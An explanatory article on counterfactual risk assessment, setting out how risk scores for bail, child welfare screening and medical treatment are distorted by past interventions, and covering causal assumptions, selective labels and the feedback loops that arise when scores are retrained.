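# Counterfactual risk assessment: predicting outcomes that past decisions have altered

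## Why a risk score trained on past cases can mislead

An ordinary risk assessment instrument, or risk score, uses an institution's records about a person to estimate the chance of a bad outcome, such as a missed court date or a heart attack. A judge, doctor or caseworker reads the estimate before deciding what to do. The estimate can mislead because it comes from past cases in which somebody had usually already acted, and the action changed how those cases turned out. Counterfactual risk assessment corrects for this by estimating how likely the bad outcome would be if an official or doctor made one specified decision, most often to do nothing.

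Judges see such scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment, which draws on age and criminal history. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that put more than 60% of the US population in jurisdictions with a tool of this general kind. In child welfare, call screeners take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. US agencies receive over 4.1 million such calls a year, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020). Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a score since August 2016. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) describes a model that uses hundreds of data elements to predict whether a child named in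 a report will later enter foster care. Doctors can use QRISK3, which estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, when deciding whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol.

The person reading the score makes the final decision and may give the score little weight. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores, paid attention to extremely high or low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an error that moves a family to the bottom of the scale matters more than an error of the same size in the middle.

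To build most of these tools, analysts collect closed cases, record what the institution knew about each one when the decision was due, and fit a model that uses this information, called features, to predict the outcome that followed. Many include every feature they can get. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports a widely shared view that informative features will improve the predictions and the model will harmlessly ignore the rest. The analysts then test the model on cases they held back, and if its predictions match the outcomes, the institution starts to score new people. This procedure ignores what the judge or doctor did after the features were recorded and before the outcome occurred.

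*Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) shows how much that omission can matter with a well-known medical case, which Caruana and colleagues discussed in 2015. Researchers built a model to predict death among hospital patients with pneumonia, so that doctors could treat those at high risk and send the others home. The model gave asthmatics a *lower* risk of dying. The researchers traced this to an existing policy of admitting asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that relied on the score might have given asthmatics less of the treatment that had lowered their risk.

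### Two groups in the wrong order

Suppose a court released 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, F and G, to await trial, and helped some of them get to their hearings with a reminder and a ride. This help cuts the rate of missed court dates from 50% to 10% in group F and from 25% to 5% in group G. The court helped 80% of group F and 10% of group G, choosing the recipients within each group by lottery.

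Some notation is useful here. D is the decision: D = 0 is the baseline, release without help, and D = 1 is help. X stands for the recorded features, in this case only the person's group. Y is the observed outcome, equal to 1 if the defendant missed the date and 0 otherwise. Each defendant also has two *potential outcomes*: Y(0) is what would happen without help, and Y(1) is what would happen with it. The court observes Y(0) for the people it left alone and Y(1) for the people it helped, and it never observes both for the same person:

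Y = (1 − D) · Y(0) + D · Y(1)

In group F, 100 of the 200 defendants without help missed their court dates, as did 80 of the 800 with help, for a total of 180 in 1,000. In group G, 225 of the 900 defendants without help missed theirs, as did 5 of the 100 with help, for a total of 230 in 1,000.

| | Group F | Group G |
|---|---|---|
| Share who received help | 80% | 10% |
| Missed dates without help | 50% | 25% |
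| Missed dates with help | 10% | 5% |
| Missed dates on record | 18% | 23% |

An ordinary model estimates E[Y|X], the average observed outcome among people with features X. It is called an *observational model* because it describes risk under the decisions the court made. Here it gives 18% for F and 23% for G, so it ranks G as the riskier group. A *counterfactual model* aims to estimate the baseline risk E[Y(0)|X], which is the risk without help. That risk is 50% for F and 25% for G, so F is the riskier group.

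The distance between the two quantities follows from the definition of Y. Write π(X) for the propensity, the chance that a person with features X received the intervention. Then

E[Y(0)|X] − E[Y|X] = π(X) · E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X, D = 1]

The observational model understates baseline risk by the share of people who had help, multiplied by how much the help reduced their risk. For F that is 0.8 × 40 = 32 percentage points; for G it is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The understatement is largest where the institution intervened often and effectively. Coston and colleagues warn that an ordinary score will underestimate baseline risk for cases that responded to treatment in the past. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) also reports experiments in which models that ignored treatment effects performed poorly. More data would not correct the error, because with a million defendants in each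 group the model would still return 18% and 23%, with less uncertainty.

The court again has 900 places for help, now for a new intake of 1,000 people from each group. If it fills them from the highest observational score down, all 900 go to group G. Missed dates fall to 70 in G but rise to 500 in F, so the total is 570, compared with 410 under the old practice. If the court ranks people by baseline risk instead, the places go to F and the total is 390. Baseline risk does well here partly because F also gains more from help than G does, but in other cases the riskiest people may not be the ones who benefit most.

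QRISK3 has the same flaw in a milder form. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, point out that its developers started with people who were not taking statins and ignored any statin use that began later. Some of those people later took statins, so the published risks are lower than the risk of a person who stays untreated. A doctor who reads the score as untreated risk may leave patients without a drug they need. Doctors have good reason to read it that way. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, observe that offering treatment to people with high scores implicitly assumes that the score is the risk without treatment. *From algorithms to action* points out that an ordinary model instead estimates the chance of the outcome if doctors keep choosing treatments as they did in the past. A doctor who uses the model to choose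 a treatment may break that assumption by choosing differently.

### Altered outcomes and missing outcomes

Past decisions can change the outcomes that a risk score is trained on. When a call screener refers a family for investigation, a caseworker visits and perhaps arranges services. Six months later, the county checks whether anyone has reported the family again. It records this outcome for every family, investigated or not. For an investigated family, the recorded outcome is Y(1), the outcome if the family is investigated, and the investigation may have changed it. This is hard to notice in the data because no entries are missing.

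A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail has no opportunity to skip a court date, so there is no outcome to record. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which outcomes are recorded only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term and used bail as its example. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the software would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, but there were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the software would have approved.

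In both situations, Y(0) is unknown for the cases with D = 1. The investigated family has a misleading number in its place, and the detained defendant has a blank. The blank is safer in one respect, because an analyst can see that the outcome is missing, unless it has been recorded as a zero. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes the observed outcome as the true outcome multiplied by an indicator for release, which gives every detained defendant a zero. Anyone who mistook those zeros for good behaviour would conclude that the people judges detained most often were the safest to release. Deleting the blank rows does not solve the problem either, because judges do not choose at random whom to release, and the people they release may differ from the people they detain.

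The choice of outcome can determine which of the two problems an analyst faces. The first version of Allegheny County's tool predicted both a repeat report and a child's removal from home; later versions predict removal alone. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score for repeat reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is closer to the harm that screeners care about, but the county observes it only for families it investigates. As Coston and colleagues note, removal therefore cannot be used to estimate the risk to a child whose family it doesn't investigate. They used repeat reports in their study of the county's calls.

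### When ordinary prediction is enough

If the decision has no effect on the outcome, then Y(0) = Y(1) for everyone, the gap in the formula above is zero, and an ordinary model estimates the right quantity. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas do not affect the weather. Someone who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

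They put the distinction into one line of calculus. If u(D, Y) is the payoff from decision D when the outcome is Y, then

du/dD = ∂u/∂D + (∂u/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂D)

The first term is the direct value of the decision. It depends on the level of Y, as the value of an umbrella depends on whether it rains, so evaluating it requires a prediction. The second term contains ∂Y/∂D, the effect of the decision on the outcome, which requires causal inference to estimate. This effect is zero in a pure prediction problem and nonzero in an intervention problem.

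Their worked example is hip and knee replacement, using data on 98,090 Medicare patients who had the surgery in 2010. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is worth having only if the patient will live long enough to enjoy the result. The useful prediction is therefore whether the patient will die within the year. Because surgery can itself kill, the decision to operate could affect this outcome, making ∂Y/∂D nonzero again. They therefore left out deaths in the first month and predicted deaths over the following eleven.

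Kleinberg and colleagues also list bail among their prediction problems, although jail affects whether a defendant commits a crime outside it. Bail resembles the umbrella example because the outcome under detention needs no forecast, so the judge has to estimate only the risk if the defendant goes free. That risk is still Y(0), and past cases show it only for the people whom judges released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this complication in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compare an algorithm with judges.

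Ordinary prediction is also sound when nobody in the past data received the intervention, or when the user wants to know what will happen under current practice. A doctor telling a patient how the illness usually goes with the usual care does not need Y(0). Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, say on similar grounds that calling every non-causal model futile or harmful is an overstatement. They are right that a model can predict well without identifying causes, but their defence applies less well once a clinic uses the prediction to decide who gets treated. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, put the limit of ordinary prediction at about that point.

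### Where the idea came from

Schulam and Saria trace potential outcomes to work by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman, in 1923, and Donald Rubin, in 1978. James Robins extended them in 1986 to sequences of treatments over time. For most of that time, researchers used potential outcomes to measure the effects of treatments, but Schulam and Saria used them to build a model that predicts how a measurement such as lung capacity will develop under a chosen course of treatment, including no treatment. In their experiments, the way doctors had chosen treatments in the training data affected the risk predictions of ordinary models but not those of this model. This result depends on assumptions about the doctors' past decisions, chiefly that the data include everything that guided them.

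Coston, Alan Mishler, Edward Kennedy and Alexandra Chouldechova applied this approach to the scores that officials use. Earlier researchers had built counterfactual models for medicine, but they tested them against observed outcomes, or only on untreated people. Coston and colleagues redefined the standard measures of accuracy and fairness in terms of Y(0) and showed how to estimate them from treated and untreated cases together. In medicine, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) evaluates predictions by estimating how long patients who began statins would have gone without a cardiovascular event had they never started. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that models of E[Y|X], which are fitted to all past cases without accounting for the decisions made in them, were still the more common kind.

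## Risk under a stated decision: the definition and its assumptions

The court in the example of groups F and G could ask four questions about a defendant's risk, and it would get a different answer to each from its records.

| Quantity | Question | Group F | Group G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk | How often do people like this miss court if we help the share we usually help? | 18% | 23% |
| Baseline risk | How often would they miss it if we helped nobody? | 50% | 25% |
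| Risk with help | How often would they miss it if we helped everybody? | 10% | 5% |
| Effect of help | How far would help change the rate? | −40 points | −20 points |

Observed risk, E[Y|X], suits a clerk deciding how many hearings to schedule, because the number of no-shows depends on the help the court will actually give. Baseline risk, E[Y(0)|X], suits a judge who wants to know whether a defendant can go home without support. A judge needs E[Y(1)|X] if she has already decided to offer support and wants to know whether it will be enough. The effect of help, E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X], matters to an official who has too few support places for everyone. Baseline risk alone does not determine this effect. A group whose risk fell only from 50% to 45% with help would have the same baseline risk as F but gain an eighth as much.

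Observed risk is a mixture, and the court sets the proportions:

E[Y|X] = (1 − π(X)) · E[Y|X, D = 0] + π(X) · E[Y|X, D = 1]

For F, observed risk is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. If the court halved the share of F that it helps, from 80% to 40%, observed risk would rise to 34%, even though each defendant's chance of appearing with help, and without it, would be unchanged. Baseline risk would stay at 50%. In medicine, the mixture can be hard to describe. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) note in *The risks of risk assessment* that "current care" often has no clear definition, so a doctor cannot tell what it would mean for a given patient or what would count as more aggressive treatment.

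Medical researchers usually call the estimation of E[Y(0)|X] or E[Y(1)|X] *prediction under interventions*. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, prefer this name to "counterfactual prediction" because the outcome is still in the future when a doctor reads the score, so the prediction need not contradict anything that has happened. They also call such risks individualised rather than individual. A baseline risk of 50% is an average over everyone who shares a defendant's recorded features, and some of those people would appear in court whatever happened.

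### Three assumptions

Y(0) is not observed for people who received help, so Coston and colleagues estimate baseline risk under three standard assumptions from causal inference: consistency, exchangeability and positivity.

Consistency is the assumption that the earlier equation for the recorded outcome, Y = (1 − D) · Y(0) + D · Y(1), holds. It requires that "no help" mean the same thing for everyone with D = 0, and that helping one defendant not change whether another turns up. In 2020 van Geloven and colleagues described a subtler way this assumption can fail. If patients knew that a treatment was unavailable, they might behave differently, and their risk in a world without the treatment would then differ from the risk of an untreated patient in our world, where it is available.

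Exchangeability means that, among people with the same recorded features, Y(0) is independent of the decision:

Y(0) ⊥ D | X

Defendants the court helped would, without help, have missed court at the same rate as similar defendants it did not help. The lottery guarantees this in the example. In real records, an unmeasured confounder can make it false, and nobody can test for that with the records alone, because a test would need Y(0) for the people who received the intervention.

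Analysts therefore must justify exchangeability using what they know about the decisions. Coston and colleagues consider it reasonable for child welfare calls because their data cover most of the information that screeners use. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, have stronger support for it because they study Utah courts where judges made the first release decision from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same material that the judges saw.

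Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, class unobserved counterfactual outcomes as an *identification problem*, which a larger sample does not reduce. Only a different kind of data, or an assumption, can resolve it. They object that researchers often assume by convention that missing outcomes resemble the recorded outcomes of similar people, whether or not that is credible. Exchangeability is an assumption of this type, so a counterfactual model deserves only as much trust as the case for exchangeability at the institution in question.

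Positivity means that every kind of case had some chance of receiving the baseline decision:

P(π(X) < 1) = 1

If a hospital sent every asthmatic with pneumonia to intensive care, its records would include no such patient who was sent home, and an analyst could not learn from those records alone how risky sending one home would be. Coston and colleagues suggest removing such cases, on the grounds that a decision-maker who already knows what to do doesn't need a score. That is sensible if the hospital is content with its rule, but records made under the rule can't help it decide whether to change the rule. Officials who follow a score closely can also remove the variation in decisions that positivity requires.

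Luijken and colleagues point out that positivity is harder to satisfy in prediction than in a study of average effects, because both decisions must be possible for every combination of the features in the model. Coston and colleagues had more than 30,000 calls and over 1,000 features for each, so very few calls can have matched on every feature. Where matching calls are missing, a model uses similar ones, so its estimates depend partly on its assumptions about similarity.

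Estimating baseline risk requires fewer assumptions than estimating the effect of intervening. To estimate the effect, an analyst must also assume that Y(1) is independent of the decision given X, and that every kind of case had some chance of receiving the intervention.

### From the assumptions to a model

With these assumptions in place, the derivation takes two lines:

E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y(0)|X, D = 0]  (exchangeability)

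E[Y(0)|X, D = 0] = E[Y|X, D = 0]  (consistency)

In the first line, exchangeability lets the analyst narrow the average from everyone with features X to those among them who received the baseline decision. Positivity guarantees that such people exist. In the second line, consistency lets the analyst replace their potential outcome with their recorded one. The court's files contain everything in the final expression. Of the 200 people in F who went without help, 100 missed their dates, so F's baseline risk is 50%.

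Nothing in the arithmetic shows when an assumption has failed. Suppose a clerk, instead of a lottery, had given the 800 places to people who mentioned trouble getting to court, that nobody wrote this down, and that only 40 of the remaining 200 missed their dates. The same calculation would put F's baseline risk at 20%, although it is still 50%.

The derivation also gives a way to train a model. The analyst excludes every past case that received the intervention, trains a model on the rest, and uses it to score everyone, including the kind of people who used to receive the intervention. The analyst can use any model that outputs probabilities.

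The remaining cases may have a different mix of features from the people the model will score. In the example, 200 people remain from F and 900 from G, although each group started with 1,000. The analyst can correct the mix by giving each case the weight 1/(1 − π(X)), which is 5 for F and about 1.1 for G, so that each group again counts as 1,000 people. A model flexible enough to give each group its own rate will estimate 50% and 25% with or without the weights. A cruder model that could learn only a single rate for everybody would estimate 30% without weights and the correct average, 37.5%, with them. When Coston and colleagues tried reweighting on the child welfare calls, it brought no improvement, probably because they had plenty of data and a flexible model. Because the weights are computed from X, they correct only for differences in X.

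Exchangeability sometimes depends on information that the user will not have. Model developers tend to choose features because a doctor can obtain them at the bedside and they predict well, as Luijken and colleagues observe, and those features may not account for everything that guided past treatment. The analyst can use the fuller set X to fit the model and then average over whatever the user cannot supply. If V stands for the features that the user has, and X includes V, then

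E[Y(0)|V] = E[ E[Y|X, D = 0] | V ]

The features must also predate the decision, or at least not result from it. *The risks of risk assessment* describes a model of death from covid-19 built on the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom. In this model, current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. But the model included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it compared smokers with non-smokers who had the same respiratory health, and this hid part of the harm of smoking. French policy-makers initially took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and almost left smokers out of the country's shielding policies.

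### Adding the past decision as a feature

An ordinary model trained on all the cases can misjudge baseline risk even when the decision is included as a feature. Coston and colleagues tested this in an appendix, using 100,000 artificial cases for which they knew both potential outcomes. They set the intervention to cut each case's risk by 90% and applied it to 55% of cases, so the bad outcome occurred in 17% of all cases, compared with 40% if nobody had intervened. The ordinary model did worse than the counterfactual model and severely underestimated baseline risk for the cases that had received the intervention.

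A model that includes the decision D among its features estimates E[Y|X, D]. For a case with D = 1, this is the risk *with* the intervention, which is low because the intervention worked. Anyone who reads it as baseline risk will again mistake a case that the intervention helped for one that was low-risk without it.

An analyst could avoid this by entering D = 0 for everybody. The model would then estimate E[Y|X, D = 0], as the training recipe does, and need the same assumptions. PREDICT, a cardiovascular model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand, shows what can go wrong. For one woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, it predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If the user changes the medication field to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%.

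Nobody should advise her to stop taking the medication on that basis. Van Geloven and colleagues (2024) suggest that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, both led doctors to prescribe the drug and raised the patients' risk. They add that training only on people who were not taking the drug would also have given about 8%. Excluding treated cases therefore works only when the features account for the reasons behind past decisions. Otherwise it fails in the same way as the extra feature.

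### Choosing the baseline

Coston and colleagues say that most settings have a natural baseline, which is often to do nothing, such as not investigating the family or not giving the student extra support. In practice, "nothing" can cover several things. In the Utah study, Imai and colleagues use "release" as shorthand for a judge's decision to require no cash bail in that proceeding. A defendant who gets this decision may still stay in jail, for instance because the arrest broke the terms of an earlier release, because immigration officers want to begin deportation, or because the defendant needs a psychiatric evaluation.

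The definition of D = 0 affects what the estimate means, because the study's outcomes, new arrests and missed court dates, cannot occur while a defendant is in custody. If D = 0 means the judge's decision, then E[Y(0)|X] averages over people who went home and people who could not, so it will tend to understate the risk from someone who leaves custody. Either definition is legitimate, but a judge who wants to know the risk from a defendant at liberty should not use an estimate based on the ruling.

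Supervision raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a court supervised half of the defendants it released, chosen by lottery, and 20% of them missed a hearing, compared with 40% of the others. If the records showed only "released", baseline risk would be 30%, which is wrong for both kinds of release. If the court then abolished supervision, the figure would rise to 40% without any change in the defendants. Baseline risk would therefore depend on past practice, which is the same weakness that made observed risk unsuitable.

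If the records show which version was used in each case, the analyst can treat each version as a separate decision with its own potential outcome. Imai and colleagues' method allows any number of decisions, and they list four for Utah: release without bail, low cash bail, high cash bail, and remand, which keeps the defendant in jail with no chance to post bail. This approach requires every kind of defendant to have had some chance of each decision the analyst wants to assess, and it leaves fewer past cases for each estimate. If the records do not show which version was used, the analyst can only say what mixture of versions the baseline contains. Luijken and colleagues ask developers to specify the options, the population, the moment of use, the outcome and its time horizon, and the predictors before building anything. They accept a well-defined standard of care as one of the options, which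 suits settings where nobody would seriously consider doing nothing.

### When one person's decision affects another

We write Y(0) on the assumption that a person's outcome does not depend on decisions made about anyone else. Suppose two brothers in group F are due in court on the same morning, and the court gives one of them a ride. If the other brother rides along, his record shows D = 0 even though he was helped. Each brother then has four potential outcomes instead of two, because his attendance depends on both decisions.

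*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) writes the assumption for a series of n patients as

Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is patient i's treatment. The outcome on the left could depend on everyone's treatment; the equation states that it depends only on the patient's own. It still allows earlier treatments to influence later patients indirectly. That study concerns risk models that hospitals keep updating, so the way doctors treated the first hundred patients can alter the score, and hence the treatment, of the next. The assumption holds as long as the later patient's outcome *under a given treatment* stays the same.

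Coston and colleagues consider it unlikely that investigating one family would change another family's outcome. The claim would be much harder to defend for children in the same family, so they assigned the same decision to every child in a family. This solution works when people affect one another only within small groups that the data identify. It would not help if, for example, caseworkers had so many investigations that each new one took time away from the others.

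### Outcomes that only the intervention can reveal

This method fails when the outcome is a child's placement outside the home, because Allegheny County observes placement only for the families it investigates. No case with D = 0 has a usable outcome, so E[Y|X, D = 0] cannot be computed. An analyst who trains a model on the investigated families estimates E[Y(1)|X], the chance of placement *if a caseworker investigates*. This is not baseline risk, but a screener may find it useful because it indicates how often an investigation would uncover something serious.

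Bail is the easier case because its missing outcomes belong to detained defendants, for whom D = 1. The released defendants therefore supply the average the derivation needs, provided that exchangeability and positivity hold. In child placement, the outcomes are missing for cases with D = 0, and even perfect exchangeability would not recover them.

Medicine has many scores trained only on patients who received the intervention. *The risks of risk assessment* cites a review of 58 studies that built models for patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only data from patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to put a new patient on it. A doctor can use such a model to estimate a patient's risk of dying on the machine, but not to tell whether the patient would do better without it.

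### Decisions that unfold over time

So far D has stood for a single decision. But a doctor who does not prescribe statins today may prescribe them next year, so "without treatment" is ambiguous. It could mean that the patient never starts treatment before the outcome is due, or only that the patient does not start today and doctors prescribe as usual afterwards.

Suppose 1,000 untreated patients visit a clinic. A year later, 400 of them have high blood pressure and 600 do not. Doctors treat 300 of the 400, chosen at random, and none of the 600. Without treatment, 30% of those with high blood pressure and 10% of the others would later have a heart attack. The drug cuts the risk for those with high blood pressure from 30% to 15%.

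If nobody ever received the drug, there would be 120 + 60 = 180 heart attacks, a risk of 18%. If doctors left everyone untreated now and followed their usual practice later, there would be 45 heart attacks among the 300 patients treated later, 30 among the 100 with untreated high blood pressure and 60 among the rest, a risk of 13.5%. If an analyst deletes everyone who ever started the drug, 90 heart attacks remain among 700 patients, or 13%. This figure estimates neither of these risks, because the deletion removed mostly high-risk people.

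*Scalable Counterfactual Risk Estimation for Rare Events in Longitudinal Data* (2026) sets out what an analyst needs in order to recover the never-treated risk. Exchangeability and positivity must hold at every point where someone could start treatment, given the patient's history up to then. A result called the *g-formula* then gives the answer. For a single later decision, with L for the patient's condition at that time, it is

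never-treated risk = Σ P(L | X, untreated so far) · E[Y | X, L, never treated]

where the sum runs over the possible conditions. In the clinic this is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%. The analyst uses the untreated patients' outcomes within each condition, but takes the proportions from everyone who was untreated at the start.

The gap between the two meanings can be large in real data. In 2020, van Geloven and colleagues used records of 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old, they estimated a 59–62% chance of dying within ten years if no transplants took place, and 43% if transplants continued as they had in the past. The patient's chance of dying *before* receiving a transplant was 34%, a third quantity that readers could mistake for either of the others.

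Luijken and colleagues work through the choice for high-risk births. At the start of labour, a woman and her doctors want to know the risk of a serious complication, to her or the baby, within 72 hours. One option is to estimate it for vaginal delivery with no caesarean at any point. Another is to fix vaginal delivery for the first hour and leave later decisions to usual practice. With aₖ = 0 for a decision against a caesarean in hour k, and Aₖ for whatever doctors would ordinarily decide, the two risks are

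P(Y(a₀ = 0, a₁ = 0, …, a₇₁ = 0) = 1 | X₀)

P(Y(a₀ = 0, A₁, …, A₇₁) = 1 | X₀)

The second is closer to the decision people face, since nobody in the delivery room would rule out a caesarean for three days. But it depends on the habits of the doctors in the training data, so it carries over only to hospitals with similar habits. The first does not depend on those habits, but it describes a course of action that few would follow. Luijken and colleagues also define a compromise, the risk under an explicit rule, such as performing a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal. Such a rule can be realistic and still mean the same thing in every hospital. Keogh and van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, note that earlier studies were limited to untreated risk, and they cover other fixed strategies, including starting treatment at once and staying on it.

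For a patient who already takes a drug, "untreated" and "do nothing now" differ even more, because being untreated means stopping the drug and doing nothing means continuing it. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* builds separate models for the two, using the records of four million people in the United Kingdom. Some models estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease if she takes no blood pressure drugs throughout, and others estimate it if she continues with whatever treatment she has now.

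Repeat visits bring a further problem, which the study illustrates with Jane, an imaginary 65-year-old with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. One of its models, which takes the effect of blood pressure drugs from clinical trials, estimates her risk at 17.25% without the drugs and 12.79% with them. Three months after she starts treatment, her blood pressure is 120. Nothing else has changed, so her risk on the drugs should still be about 12.79%, but the model now gives 11.05%. It counts the benefit twice, once through the drug and once through the lower blood pressure that the drug produced. Her estimated risk without the drugs also falls, to 14.96%, because her blood pressure at the second visit already reflects the decision made at the first. The study corrects this by using her blood pressure from before treatment at both visits, which gives 17.54% without the drugs and 13.01%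 with them each time.

Some baselines are hard to define even with this care. It is clear what it means not to start statins for ten years, but much less clear what ten years without any "lifestyle intervention" would mean or how to measure it. Long horizons also make positivity harder to satisfy, because few people stick to one course of treatment for a decade. When the researchers checked one of their models by reweighting the people who had done so, a small number of patients received most of the total weight. In such cases, van Geloven and colleagues suggest predicting over a shorter period. For example, if doctors treat every patient of a certain kind within a year, the records contain no data on how such patients fare untreated in the second year.

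## What happens when a score changes the decisions it learns from

An institution adopts a risk score to change some of its decisions. If it succeeds, its next records will reflect the new decisions. If the intervention has any effect, observed risk will then change with the share of people who receive it, while baseline risk can stay the same.

### A retraining loop

Suppose 1,000 similar defendants come before a court each year. Without help, 50% would miss a hearing; with help, 10% would. At first the court helps 20% of them, chosen by lottery, so 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% miss a hearing. An analyst trains an ordinary risk score on that year's records, and the court decides to help everyone who scores 30% or more. The next year's defendants all score 42%. Staff manage to help 95% of them, and the share who miss a hearing falls to 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 10% = 12%.

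The analyst then retrains the score on the latest year's data. Every defendant now scores 12%, which looks safe, so the court withdraws its help and half of them miss their hearings.

| Year | Score in use | Share helped | Missed hearings on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 20% | 42% |
| 2 | 42% | 95% | 12% |
| 3 | 12% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 95% | 12% |
| 5 | 12% | 0% | 50% |

Each score fit the records it was trained on but was badly wrong about the year in which the court used it. From the third year on, an average of 31% of defendants missed their hearings. If the court had never retrained the original score, the rate would have stayed at 12%.

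Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, simulated a similar sequence. The first score cut the rate of bad outcomes from about 50% to about 3%, and they estimated that a naively retrained replacement would push the rate back up by 47 percentage points. They call the distortion *performative bias* and define it as the risk for people with features X while a score is in use, minus their risk when no score is in use. In the court's second year, it is 12% − 42%, or −30 percentage points.

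The scores in such a loop don't have to swing so widely. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) studied repeated retraining in general, assuming that a higher score prompts a larger intervention. Each new score is then a decreasing function h of the previous one, and retraining would leave exactly one value unchanged. If h has a slope of −1 or steeper at that value, the scores eventually alternate between two numbers. If the interventions respond weakly enough to the score, and the risk responds weakly enough to the interventions, the scores settle at that value.

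The scores would settle if the court dropped its threshold and instead helped a share of defendants equal to their score. Each new score would then be 50% − 0.4 × (current score), so successive scores would run 42%, 33%, 37%, 35% and then stay near 36%. The court would then help 36% of defendants and 36% would miss their hearings, so the score would be accurate given the help it prompts. Liley and colleagues give an example in which such a stable point does not make the best use of a limited budget for intervention.

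They also describe how the loop could mislead doctors about a drug. Suppose a score for emergency hospital admissions correctly treats a certain prescription as a risk factor, and doctors respond by taking patients off the drug. An analyst who fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger, because many of the patients listed as taking it had stopped. Liley and colleagues also prove that a better method of fitting a score can have worse measured performance once interventions are under way, so an institution might reject an update it should accept.

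These swings depend on officials responding to the score. The caseworkers in Wildeman's transcripts were unlikely to change a decision to match the score, so the swings would be much smaller in an office like theirs.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances, such as promises, that do something instead of describing something.

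Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a *distribution map*, which assigns to each possible model the distribution of features and outcomes that would arise if an institution used it. Write θ for the model's parameters and P(θ) for the resulting distribution. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its *performative risk* is

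PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from P(θ)

"Risk" here means average prediction error, not the chance of a bad outcome. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that it produces itself:

θ_stable = the θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from P(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model therefore returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with no flat stretches) and a small change in the model produces only a small enough change in the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. The court's threshold violates the last condition, because moving a score from 29% to 30% changes the court's decision and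 greatly changes the outcome. No score is stable in this case, because predicting 12% leads to an actual rate of 50%, and predicting 50% leads to an actual rate of 12%.

Stable and optimal models can differ, as a biased coin illustrates. Let X be 1 or −1, and suppose the chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where a model with parameter θ predicts 1/2 + θX. The number ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. With squared error, Perdomo and colleagues find

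θ_stable = μ/(1 − ε) and θ_optimal = μ/(1 − 2ε)

If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable model predicts a 72.2% chance of heads when X = 1, which matches the resulting chance. The optimal model predicts 75%, but heads then comes up 72.5% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.2000 compared with 0.2006 for the stable model, because its prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

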